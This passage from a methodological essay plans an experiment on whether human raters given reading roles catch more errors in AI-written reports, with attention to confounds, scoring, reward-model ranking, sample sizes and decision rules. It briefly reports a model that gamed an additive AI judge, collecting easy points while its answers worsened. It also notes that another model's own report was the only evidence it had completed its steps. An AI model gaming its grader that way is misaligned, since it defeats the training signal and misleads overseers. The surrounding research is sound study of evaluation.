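Raters who take on a role have a procedure to learn and a form to fill in, so they tend to spend longer. Even a useless procedure could then seem to work, because most people find more errors in three hours than in two. Regnell and colleagues summarize a 1998 experiment at Maryland with 66 students, in which PBR readers found more errors than ad hoc readers but were less productive, which suggests that they took longer. The remedy is to give every group the same hours for training and reading, and to count any exercise as reading time. Time that the exercise takes away from looking for errors should count against the role.

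A role also looks effective when compared with a weak alternative, such as the Bosch checklist. If only the raters with roles are told to check the budget and the denominators, those instructions alone could explain the result. A fair checklist would contain all fifteen questions from the end user's, adversary's and auditor's procedures, reworded so that anyone can answer them. Someone who expects the checklist to outperform the roles should write and pilot it.

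Having raters build something, such as a purchase form, could raise detection simply because it forces them to pay attention. In *Assessing the Impact of Active Guidance for Defect Detection*, Lanubile and Calefato (2004) note that most experiments compare a general checklist with role-specific procedures, which changes both the reader's focus and the amount of active work. They compared full PBR procedures with checklists written for each perspective, so that only the active work differed. In their study of 43 graduate students, they found no evidence that the active work helped the students find more errors or find them faster, and the students accepted the checklists more readily. In a test on AI output, some raters without roles should also do an exercise.

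### Five groups of raters

These remedies lead to five groups. Each group consists of teams of three, and every rater has the same documents, training time and reading time. The coverage figures are invented.

| Group | What the three raters do | Team coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Usual reading | Each reads by his or her own method | 40% |
| Shared checklist | All answer the same fifteen questions | 45% |
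| Shared task | All answer the fifteen questions and write down the evidence for each main claim | 54% |
| One role | All follow the same role's procedure (averaged over the three roles) | 57% |
| Different roles | One follows each role's procedure | 58% |

Comparing neighboring rows isolates one change at a time:

- **Shared checklist and usual reading:** the effect of having good questions to answer.
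- **Shared task and shared checklist:** the effect of active work.
- **One role and shared task:** the effect of concentrating on one stakeholder's needs, with five questions and an exercise to match.
- **Different roles and one role:** the effect of variety, which is the complementarity gain.

Comparing rows that are further apart combines these effects. Comparing different roles with the shared checklist, which is roughly the Bosch comparison, measures active work, focus and variety together. Comparing one role with the shared checklist measures only active work and focus, and comparing one role with usual reading adds the effect of the questions. Comparing the shared task with usual reading measures the effect of questions and active work without roles. In the invented figures, a company that compared only different roles with usual reading, as NASA did, would see a gain of 18 points and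 might credit the mix of roles, although variety supplied just one point.

Managers may care most about the comparison between different roles and the shared task. Both teams cover the same fifteen questions, but in one team everyone answers all of them and in the other the members divide them up. If dividing them up doesn't help, the company doesn't need to teach three procedures.

The last two groups can share raters. An end user who works alone follows the same instructions whether or not the other two members of the team are end users, so the experimenter can form both kinds of team on paper from the same lists, as in the calculation from the Lund data. This works only if no rater learns what the others are doing, because an end user who knows that an auditor is checking the sources may stop looking at them.

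The average over the three roles is the right baseline for measuring the effect of variety, but an organizer could also give everyone the best single role. The experimenter should pick that role using some documents and test it on others, to avoid overrating a role that did well by chance.

Lanubile and Calefato's design suggests an optional sixth group, in which raters have role-specific questions but no exercise. This group would show whether doing the exercise matters for raters who already have a role.

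### Source documents and expertise

If raters in different roles are given different material, the effect of the material could also be mistaken for an effect of the roles. In Farrag's experiment, access to the drafting conversation mattered far more than the personas did. Every rater should therefore have the committee's request, the AI report and all its sources. Auditors will still open the sources more often, but that is an effect of their role, and a log of opened files would show it.

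Expertise that comes with a role, like the dietitians' training, creates a similar problem. To measure the effect of the instructions alone, the experimenter should recruit everyone from the same pool and assign roles at random. In a small experiment, chance can still put the best readers in one role, so the Lund researchers balanced experience across the roles.

Random assignment shows what would happen if a company gave roles to its existing raters, whereas matching roles to expertise shows how well roles work for people who know them.

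A fair test of matching roles to expertise needs the same mix of specialists in every group. Each team could have one ward manager, one security researcher and one statistician. Some teams would get roles that fit their members' expertise, some would get the same roles shuffled so that nobody had a familiar one, and the rest would do the shared task. Comparing matched with shuffled roles would measure the effect of matching. Comparing matched roles with the shared task would show whether a diverse team needs roles at all, since specialists may bring enough variety by themselves. In the 1998 Maryland experiment, perspective-based reading (PBR) significantly helped readers with low and medium experience, at a lenient significance threshold of 0.10, but not those with high experience.

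### Testing each rater once or twice

Raters who read one AI report in their usual way and a second one in a role may do better the second time because they have practiced. NASA's experiment couldn't rule this out. *Reading perspective* reports two experiments with 229 middle school students, whose scores on a long informational text rose between the first test and the second regardless of the perspective they had. A researcher who compared only one perspective's scores before and after could have wrongly concluded that it worked.

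Some studies still use a fixed order. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts scored teaching videos alone and then revised their scores with help from an AI. The researchers had falsified some of the AI's scores. This order suits a study of how people revise their judgments, but any improvement in the experts' scores could come partly from having a second chance to think.

A crossover design balances the effects of practice, but carry-over from one role to the next is harder to deal with. Medical researchers can wait for the first drug to leave a patient's body, but as *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* points out, people can't unlearn a technique. A rater who has spent two hours reading as an adversary may keep imagining disasters when reading as an end user. Basili and colleagues didn't give anyone all three roles, partly because they expected the roles to interfere with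 each other.

Separate groups avoid both problems. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes an experiment in which online raters checked the factual accuracy of AI output. The researchers split the raters into ten groups with no overlap. One group worked without help, and the other nine had different kinds of AI assistance. The researchers spread people who had taken part in an earlier experiment evenly across the groups, so their practice couldn't favor one kind of assistance.

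The drawback is that differences between people add noise. Kitchenham, Madeyski and colleagues, in *The Importance of the Correlation in Crossover Experiments*, explain that the value of testing people twice depends on the correlation *r* between their two scores. For the same precision in comparing two methods:

reading hours in a crossover = reading hours with separate groups × (1 − *r*)

In the NASA data, *r* varied widely. Calculated from the published analyses and adjusted for method and document, it was 0.85 for the generic documents and 0.74 for the NASA documents in 1995, but only 0.29 and 0.27 in the pilot, when people worked at their desks. A crossover would therefore have needed between 15% and 73% of the hours. These correlations are rough because there were so few readers, but they suggest that a quiet room and good training make a crossover more attractive.

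Separate groups are better for testing reading roles, since carry-over would blur the differences between the roles. A baseline can recover some of the precision lost by using separate groups. Everyone first reads a different AI report in the usual way, then the experimenter assigns the groups at random and adjusts the later scores for how well each person did on the first report. Every group gets the same practice, and nobody has yet learned a procedure that could carry over. However, the baseline also takes time. If it is as long as the main reading, it saves hours overall only when *r*, the correlation between baseline and main scores, is above about 0.7.

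### Checking that raters follow their roles

If raters ignore their roles, useful roles can appear not to help. This may have happened when some NASA developers went back to their normal method. Asking raters whether they followed the procedure isn't enough, because people who are paid to follow it have a reason to say yes. Moreira had this problem with an AI model, and withdrew one version of the software for the 19-lens method because the model's own report was the only evidence that it had completed each step.

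Checking too closely whether raters follow a procedure can change how they read. Basili and colleagues warn that measuring conformance may affect how well a technique works. A rater who has to explain every step might be more careful than usual, or might run out of time. Laitenberger and colleagues considered having readers link each error to a step in the procedure, but decided against it because the extra work might affect PBR and the checklist differently.

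They relied instead on the diagrams and test cases that PBR readers had to produce anyway. The end user's purchase form, the adversary's imagined cases and the auditor's table could serve the same purpose when raters evaluate AI output. Software could save copies of this work every few minutes, a record that would have been useful at Lund. If the copies show that a rater listed all the errors first and filled in the form in the last ten minutes, the role probably had little effect on the reading.

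The Bosch researchers had no direct evidence that people had used the checklist. They assumed so because more programmers found it easy than preferred their everyday method. The software should record all five groups so that none goes unchecked, and the usual readers could also describe their method afterwards. The experimenter could test whether the checking itself affects how many errors people find by asking a random half of each group for more detailed notes and comparing the two halves.

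The main analysis should keep everyone in the group they were assigned to, even people who ignored their role. Leaving those people out would compare the most diligent role readers with all the checklist readers. A separate analysis can estimate how well the role worked for people who followed it.

### Merging and scoring the lists

When somebody merges three raters' lists into one, some of the errors they found can be left out, as in Farrag's persona review. If one group's lists go through a meeting or an AI summary while another group's are simply pooled, that difference could hide a benefit of roles or create a false one. Each group should have the same number of raters, and the experimenter should score their original, unmerged lists by the same rules. If the company plans to merge lists, it can test the merging afterwards.

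Scorers also need a rule for real errors that nobody planted. Regnell and colleagues gave no credit for these, so they could compare their results with earlier ones. At Bosch, when a reader found a real error that wasn't on the list, the researchers added it and rechecked everyone else's forms. This method is fairer, provided the people who judge the new errors don't know which group reported them. The experimenter should still report results for planted errors separately, because an unplanted error is added to the list only if a rater finds it.

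The choice of planted errors can also favor one side. *EduPanel* left out errors that raters could recognize only with specialist knowledge from outside the video. This made scoring clearer, but a similar rule in a test of roles would remove many of the errors a domain auditor is meant to find.

Ciolkowski's pooled analysis suggests that experimenters who favor their own technique can influence all of these decisions. One remedy is blinding, in which the people who score the lists don't know which group produced them, as at NASA. Blinding may be harder with AI output, because a sentence such as "an attacker could change this figure" reveals the evaluator's role.

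Moreira had the same problem when outside evaluators judged which findings were duplicates, and so removed the lens names, replaced identification codes that hinted at the lens, and shuffled the order before the evaluators saw the findings. With human raters, an assistant could also reword revealing phrases. The graders could then guess which group each list came from. If they guessed much better than chance, the blinding didn't work. Farrag's check with imaginary errors would work equally well with human graders.

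Raters can't be blind to their own instructions, but they don't need to know what the other groups are doing. The Lund students didn't know the researchers' hypotheses. Recorded training sessions of equal length and quality would keep an enthusiastic trainer from giving the roles an advantage.

Preregistration means publishing the plan before collecting the data. The plan should specify different roles versus one role as the main comparison, and state the number of documents, the scoring rules and the reasons for excluding a rater. Without a fixed number of documents, a researcher could have stopped Farrag's study early and reported a small lead for personas. After adjustment for scoring errors, the persona review was 1.9 points ahead of the single reviewer on the first 12 documents but 11.1 points behind on the other 35.

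The plan should also specify the largest difference that would be too small to matter. Farrag chose 15 points in advance, which made it possible to conclude that two reviewers were practically equal, not just that the experiment had found no difference. A 15-point threshold would be far too large for a complementarity gain, because the NASA and Lund data suggest a gain of a few points at most.

### Where the earlier experiments disagree

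These confounds may explain some of the conflicting results. PBR teams did better than readers using their usual or ad hoc methods at NASA and Kaiserslautern, but those experiments measured the combined effect of questions, active work, focus and variety. Mixing the roles hardly helped at Lund, where the lists measure variety alone, so the results don't contradict each other. The Kaiserslautern data even support the Lund finding, since Regnell and colleagues report that the roles at Kaiserslautern didn't differ significantly in how well they detected any of five classes of error.

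The inventors' involvement may explain why defect-based reading worked in some places and not in others, but so may the readers' background. Regnell and colleagues report that Hayes's pooled analysis pointed to two differences. The readers in the successful experiments knew the documents' notation better, and they lived in the United States, where cruise control, the subject of one document, was more common than in Europe. The existing data can't show which explanation is right. In a test on AI output, raters in every group should be about equally familiar with the subject of the report.

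The results on active work are harder to reconcile. Active work seemed a likely reason for PBR's success against ad hoc reading, and a preliminary study at Kaiserslautern had leaned in its favor, but Lanubile and Calefato found no benefit from it. Focus, which made a large difference in the security experiment, could also explain PBR's success, as could practice at NASA. Active work or variety may still help, and the experiments with 30 or 43 students may have been too small to show it.

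## What the experiment would have to measure

A team of raters with three roles could catch more of the errors in the sensor report than a team without roles and still give the report the same high score. Whether the roles worked would then depend on what the hospital wanted the roles to achieve. The experimenter therefore needs several outcome measures and must choose the main one before anyone starts reading.

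### Errors found

The basic record is a table with a row for each planted error and a column for each rater, like those in the Lund appendices. Detection rates and team coverage can both be calculated from it. The table should also list each error's type (a missing cost, a dropped condition, a misquoted source) and severity, because a team that finds ten misprints helps the hospital less than one that finds the tenfold error in the benefit.

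Severity should depend on what would happen if someone believed the error, such as whether the committee would make a different decision. Two people should independently grade each error's severity before the experiment, since such judgments vary. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker to look for mistakes in published AI papers. The checker classed 76 confirmed mistakes as more substantive and human reviewers classed 86 that way, but they agreed on only 62.

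The experiment needs a pilot to check how hard the planted errors are to find. Litvak found that the first set of errors he planted in psychology papers was useless because AI models caught them too easily. An error that everyone finds, or that nobody finds, can't distinguish one group of raters from another. An error's size also affects how hard it is to find. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 29% of the falsified AI scores that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off.

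A count of the errors that only one role finds is weak evidence about the effect of roles, as with the Venn diagrams from Lund. If three identical readers each find 30% of the errors independently, about 67% of the errors they find between them will be found by only one reader. If each reader instead finds half the errors of a different kind and a fifth of the others, the figure is 71%. A better measure is the gap between a role's detection rate on its own kind of error and its rate on the other kinds, averaged over many raters.

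### False alarms, time and conformance

A reported error that matches no planted defect may still be real. In Farrag's experiment, nearly 18 of the 21 findings in an average persona report matched no planted defect, and nobody checked how many of those were real problems. Graders should classify every reported error as planted, real but unplanted, false, or undecided.

Making more comments doesn't always mean catching more errors. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 made 704 comments without extended reasoning and caught 66 planted errors. With extended reasoning, it made 512 comments and caught 71.

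Time per true error combines reading time and false alarms in one measure. It is the total time a team uses, including the time someone spends checking its list, divided by the number of different true errors it finds. Suppose two teams each spend a total of six hours reading, and checking a reported error takes ten minutes. One team finds 13.1 true errors and raises 6 false alarms, which works out to 42 minutes per true error. The other uses roles, finds 13.6 true errors and raises 12 false alarms, which works out to 45 minutes. The team with roles has better coverage but needs more time per true error. The total should also include training time, though a company that uses the procedures for years can spread it over many reports.

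Experimenters can measure conformance from the saved forms and logs, for example as the share of required steps a rater completed before the last quarter of the session.

### Whether the score gets better

Finding errors and scoring a report are different tasks. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked some crowdworkers to mark particular kinds of error in AI answers and others to rate the same answers from 1 to 5. Refusals lowered the overall rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. So a rater can notice a wrong figure and still give a high score to a helpful, well-written report.

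The overall impression also affects how well people detect errors. In a study by Hosking and colleagues, people marked an answer as less factual when it answered the wrong question, although its facts didn't depend on the question. Compared with the researchers' own careful marking, crowdworkers under-reported factual errors and misrepresentations of the request by 5 to 8 percentage points in cautious answers and by 17 to 22 points in assertive ones, the style in which AI research reports are usually written.

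EduPanel shows why an experimenter should record detection and ratings separately, since a count of detected errors wouldn't show whether the ratings changed. The experts caught 44% of the falsified AI scores, with a 10% false-alarm rate, but they revised their own ratings only slightly more often after seeing a falsified score (21%) than a sound one (17%). An expert who spots a bad AI score may be right to keep their own, so the small difference isn't necessarily a mistake.

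To test ranking accuracy, the experimenter can make two versions of the sensor report, identical except that one has more serious errors. Different teams should score the two versions, because anyone who read both would spot the differences. Ranking accuracy is then the chance that a randomly chosen team that read the better version scored it higher than a randomly chosen team scored the worse one. Ties count as half, so guessing gives 50%.

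### Why ranking matters most for training

If a company uses ratings to train a model, ranking accuracy should be the main outcome. The reward model that learns to predict people's preferences usually relies on a formula called Bradley–Terry:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

Training depends only on the difference between the two reports' rewards, so raters who are equally harsh on both have no effect. If raters find five errors in each report but prefer the worse one, the model learns to write more like it.

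Random mistakes in the ranking do limited harm. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models stayed close to their normal accuracy when a quarter of the training labels were random. On one benchmark, accuracy fell from 80% to 76% when the share of random labels rose from a quarter to half. Raters who were consistently too generous or too strict made little difference, as the formula suggests.

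Mistakes that consistently favor one style are more dangerous than random ones. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives the example of a bias that raises the chance of preferring a certain kind of response from 50% to 53%. The reward model can learn even this small a shift because it is consistent, and collecting more data doesn't reliably remove it. Training can then make the favored style more common. Reading roles could introduce such a bias if, for example, raters in the adversary role always preferred the report with more warnings, whether or not the warnings were correct. The experimenter should therefore check which reports raters wrongly prefer, as well as how often raters are wrong.

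Small improvements in accuracy may matter a good deal. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic grading during training, describes a result in which judges that were at most 81% accurate left a model worse than it started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Those thresholds won't carry over directly to people who rank long reports.

### Turning three opinions into one

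Three raters with different roles will often disagree because they have checked different things. The experimenter has to decide how to combine their work, and the choice can reverse the ranking. Suppose report A is excellent apart from the tenfold error, and report B is mediocre but has no serious errors. The raters score both out of 10:

| | End user | Adversary | Domain auditor | Average | Score with a veto |
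|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report A | 9 | 8 | 2 | 6.3 | 0 |
| Report B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Averaging the ratings lets report A win, because two raters who never checked the figure outweigh the one who did. A model can learn to exploit this kind of scoring during training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a model trained on medical questions with an AI judge that added up points for separate criteria. The model's score on that kind of criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. It had learned to collect easy points. When told that a baby had a fever, it wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. When the researchers grouped the training criteria and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, the score on the physicians'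 criteria recovered to 34.9.

Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. An auditor who gives scores from 2 to 9 affects the average more than an end user who gives scores from 5 to 7. Rescaling the scores to equalize influence can make the rankings less accurate. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) adjusted an AI judge's scores so that every criterion had the same influence. The judge then ranked 70% of the groups of answers entirely correctly, down from 75%. An experimenter should test any rescaling on pilot data first.

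**A veto** gives the right order here, but one rater's false alarm is enough to reject a good report. If each of three raters wrongly vetoes 5% of good reports, the team will reject about 14% of them. Vetoes also produce ties, since every rejected report gets zero. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* combined all its criteria into one all-or-nothing judgment, about two-thirds of the groups of answers received identical scores, so the model could learn nothing from comparing the answers within those groups. Fan and colleagues saw a similar problem when they reduced the judge's scores to yes or no, which cut the share of fully correct rankings to 31%.

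**A union of findings** keeps every error that anyone reported, so it is the natural choice if somebody is going to correct the report. It also keeps every false alarm, and it produces a list instead of a score. Counting the errors on the list would penalize long reports, which have more places for errors, so a score also needs severity weights.

For training, the best compromise is probably to allow a veto only for serious errors that a second person has confirmed, and to average everything else. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a similar rule with AI scores, in which an answer that fails an essential criterion gets zero and any other answer gets a weighted sum. The experimenter can apply all three methods to the same raters' work, but should name the main one in advance.

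### How much complementarity to expect

Extending the earlier model of three independent readers to a whole report shows how much different roles could help. In this model, the report has equal numbers of three kinds of error, and each role suits one kind. Each reader finds half the errors that suit their role and a fifth of the others, for an average of 30% of all errors.

In a mixed trio, the specialist in a given kind of error misses it with probability 0.5, and each of the other two readers misses it with probability 0.8. All three miss it with probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the trio finds 68.0% of the errors. Three raters who share a role find 87.5% of the errors in their specialty and 48.8% of each other kind, or 61.7% on average. Three general readers who each find 30% of every kind together find 1 − 0.7³, or 65.7%.

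| Team of three | Raters find 50% of their own kind and 20% of others | Raters find 70% of their own kind and 10% of others |
|---|---|---|
| Different roles | 68.0% | 75.7% |
| General readers (30% of everything) | 65.7% | 65.7% |
| One shared role | 61.7% | 50.5% |

The average detection rate is 30% throughout the table. In a real experiment the average would probably change too, and the experimenter would have to separate that effect from the complementarity gain. Suppose that people who read in their usual way find 25% of the errors each, so a trio of them covers 57.8%. Raters with roles find 30% on average, and a trio with different roles covers 68.0%. Of the 10.2 points gained, 7.9 come from the higher average, since a trio reading in their usual way would cover 65.7% if each found 30%. The other 2.3 points come from the roles complementing each other.

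In this model, the advantage of a mixed trio over a trio with one shared role follows a short formula:

complementarity gain = average miss rate × (gap between own kind and other kinds)²

With the first set of rates, the gain is 0.7 × 0.3², or 6.3 points. Because the formula squares the gap, weak specialization adds almost no coverage. A gap of 10 percentage points gives a gain of 0.7 points, or about one extra error found in every seven reports with 20 errors each. This makes the Lund result less surprising, because roles could direct people's attention to somewhat different things and still leave team coverage practically unchanged.

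### Why a mixed trio can't do worse than general readers, and when it can

Suppose three raters miss a particular error with probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*. The inequality of arithmetic and geometric means states that

*a* × *b* × *c* ≤ ((*a* + *b* + *c*) ÷ 3)³

and that the two sides are equal only if *a*, *b* and *c* are equal. It is the same reason that, among boxes whose length, width and height add up to a fixed total, the cube has the largest volume. The left side is the chance that the mixed trio misses the error, and the right side is the chance that three general readers with the same average miss it. In the example, 0.320 is less than 0.343.

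This needs three assumptions:

- **The averages match for every error.** Matching over the whole report isn't enough. Suppose all three roles find 60% of one kind of error, 20% of the second and 10% of the third. The overall average is still 30%, but the team covers only 56.5%, well below the general readers' 65.7%, because all the roles neglect the same things.
- **Roles don't lower the average.** If the procedures take up so much time that the average falls from 30% to 28.4%, with the same gap between kinds, the 2.3-point gain disappears.
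- **Raters miss errors independently.** Three people who consult the same misleading web page may all accept the same false claim, and the multiplication no longer holds.

The comparison with one shared role needs only the last of these. For any error, the average of *a*³, *b*³ and *c*³ is at least *a* × *b* × *c*, so under independence a mixed trio is expected to find at least as many errors as the average same-role trio, though a trio using the best single role can still find more. If the mixed trio finds slightly fewer errors than the same-role average in an experiment, chance is the likely explanation. The experiment can establish whether the mixed trio's advantage is big enough to matter.

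In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) proved a similar result for methods of finding software faults. If two methods are equally good when people use either one twice, using each once instead leaves fewer faults. They illustrated this with students who looked for eight planted faults in each of two simulated railway signaling programs. Twenty-seven students checked the code and 36 tested the programs.

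| Share of faults that a pair is expected to miss | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two code checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |

In the second program, 15% of the checkers missed one of the faults, compared with 94% of the testers. Another fault was missed by 81% of the checkers and 28% of the testers. With gaps that large, combining the two groups helps, but reading code and running tests differ far more than two ways of reading the same report. An auditor who opens the sources and an end user who never does might come closer to that contrast than the roles at Lund did.

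### How many raters

Small gains need large experiments. The number of teams depends on the size of the gain and on how much coverage varies from team to team. For two groups of separate trios:

trios per group = 7.85 × (*v*₁ + *v*₂) ÷ gain²

*v*₁ and *v*₂ are the variances of team coverage in the two groups. If coverage varies only by chance, each variance is coverage × (1 − coverage) ÷ number of planted errors. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false positive when there is none.

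With 20 planted errors, the variance is 0.68 × 0.32 ÷ 20 = 0.0109 for the mixed trios and 0.657 × 0.343 ÷ 20 = 0.0113 for the general readers. Detecting the 2.3-point gain takes 7.85 × 0.0222 ÷ 0.023², or about 330 trios in each group. Detecting the 10-point gain in the other column takes about 18 per group, including a small correction for the small number of trios.

The larger of these experiments would need 1,980 people. At two hours each, they would spend nearly 4,000 hours reading, more than eight times the total for Kim and colleagues' study of scientific reviews. Planting 40 errors instead of 20 would halve the number of trios needed, but that many in a 30-page report might make readers suspicious and leave little sound text between the errors.

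These figures are minimums because teams differ in ability, which adds to both variances. If the teams' true abilities had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the numbers would rise to about 630 and 33 trios per group.

The gain from assigning a role can also vary between reports. A role might suit a report on medical devices and be useless for one on tax law. Suppose the true gain averages 2.3 points, with a standard deviation of 5 points across reports. The experiment would then need nearly 40 reports for 80% power, however many people read each one.

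### Using the same raters in many teams

Pooling lists on paper lets an experimenter reuse each rater's list in many teams. Ten people in each of three roles can form 1,000 mixed trios and 360 same-role trios. But these trios all draw on the same 30 people, which is why the NASA researchers' permutation test shuffled readers instead of teams.

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) simulates comparisons between AI models using real safety ratings, in which the same people had judged many conversations. Ignoring this reuse of raters reduced one p-value from 0.045 to 0.019. In another dataset, of toxic-comment ratings, accounting for the reuse raised the number of ratings needed on several measures from 500 to 2,500.

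Reusing the same people in the mixed and same-role trios makes the two much easier to compare, because a very good reader raises the coverage of both and most of the difference in ability cancels out. If there are 20 planted errors and chance is the only source of variation, a rough calculation suggests that about six people per role would be enough to detect the 6.3-point gain. Detecting a 2-point gain would take about 17 per role, or 51 people in total.

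The comparison with general readers has no such shortcut, because it involves different people. Detecting the 2.3-point gain would take 330 trios' worth of people per group, and forming every possible trio would reduce that only to roughly 230. An experimenter with 100 raters can therefore learn a lot about whether roles complement each other, but much less about whether they outperform a good shared task by a few points. Both comparisons still need many reports.

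### Planted errors and real ones

An experimenter can use planted errors to measure how many raters miss, but also needs errors that the AI made by itself to see whether the result applies outside the experiment. *To Err Is Human* used both planted and existing errors to test an AI checker. People confirmed that 263 of the 316 mistakes (83%) the checker had flagged in 60 papers were real. That figure didn't measure how many mistakes the checker had overlooked, so the researchers also planted 90 and found that it caught 60% of them.

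Real errors may be harder to find than planted ones. Farrag included 11 software designs, each with a defect that developers had later corrected. The four review setups each found between three and five of these defects, while the single reviewer who saw only the document found 88% of the planted defects that were visible in it. Eleven designs are too few for a firm comparison, but the gap is a reason not to rely entirely on planted errors.

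The comparison also depends on the mix of errors. Litvak spread his planted errors evenly across categories and points out that nobody knows how common each category is in real papers. If 60% of the errors in the model above are in the use of sources and suit the auditor, and 20% suit each of the other roles, the mixed trio still covers 68.0%, but three auditors cover 72.0%. Once about half the errors are of one kind, three specialists in that kind do as well as a mixed team. Planting equal numbers of errors for each role therefore favors the mixed team.

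Before the experiment begins, a few experts could spend several days listing the real errors in each unaltered report. Graders could then add any other real errors that raters report, as the Bosch researchers did. Coverage measured against this list will look too high, because the list leaves out the errors that everyone missed. It can still show whether the groups rank in the same order as they did with planted errors.

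### What would count as success or failure

The preregistered plan should state the decision rules and the smallest gain worth having. A reasonable example is three percentage points of team coverage, which means finding three more errors across five reports with 20 errors each. A hospital worried about fatal mistakes might accept a smaller gain, and a company that has to train hundreds of raters might want a larger one.

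In the table below, a gain counts as established if the estimate is at least three points and its 95% confidence interval lies above zero. It counts as too small if its whole 90% confidence interval lies below three points, which corresponds to a test at the 5% level. A precisely measured gain of two points could therefore be real and still count as too small.

| Result | What follows |
|---|---|
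| Different roles beat both one role and the shared task, and results on real errors agree | The experiment supports the transfer |
| They beat the shared task, but their gain over one role is too small | Focus helps and variety doesn't, so everyone can use the best single role |
| They beat one role, but their gain over the shared task is too small | The roles complement each other, but a team can do about as well without them |
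| Coverage improves but ranking accuracy doesn't | Roles are useful for correcting reports, but there is no case for using them to produce training data |
| Only one kind of error accounts for the gain | One specialist may be enough |
| Both gains are too small, although raters followed their roles | The experiment refutes the transfer for these roles and this kind of report |
| Both gains are too small, and many raters ignored their roles | The procedures failed in practice, but the idea behind them remains untested |
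| An interval is too wide to show either a gain or its absence | The experiment needs more raters or more reports |

If giving readers different roles raises coverage by four points but doubles the time per true error found, spending the same money on a fourth reader for a team without roles might raise coverage more. The experimenter can check this without collecting more data, by forming teams of four from the shared-task group and comparing them with mixed-role trios that cost the same.
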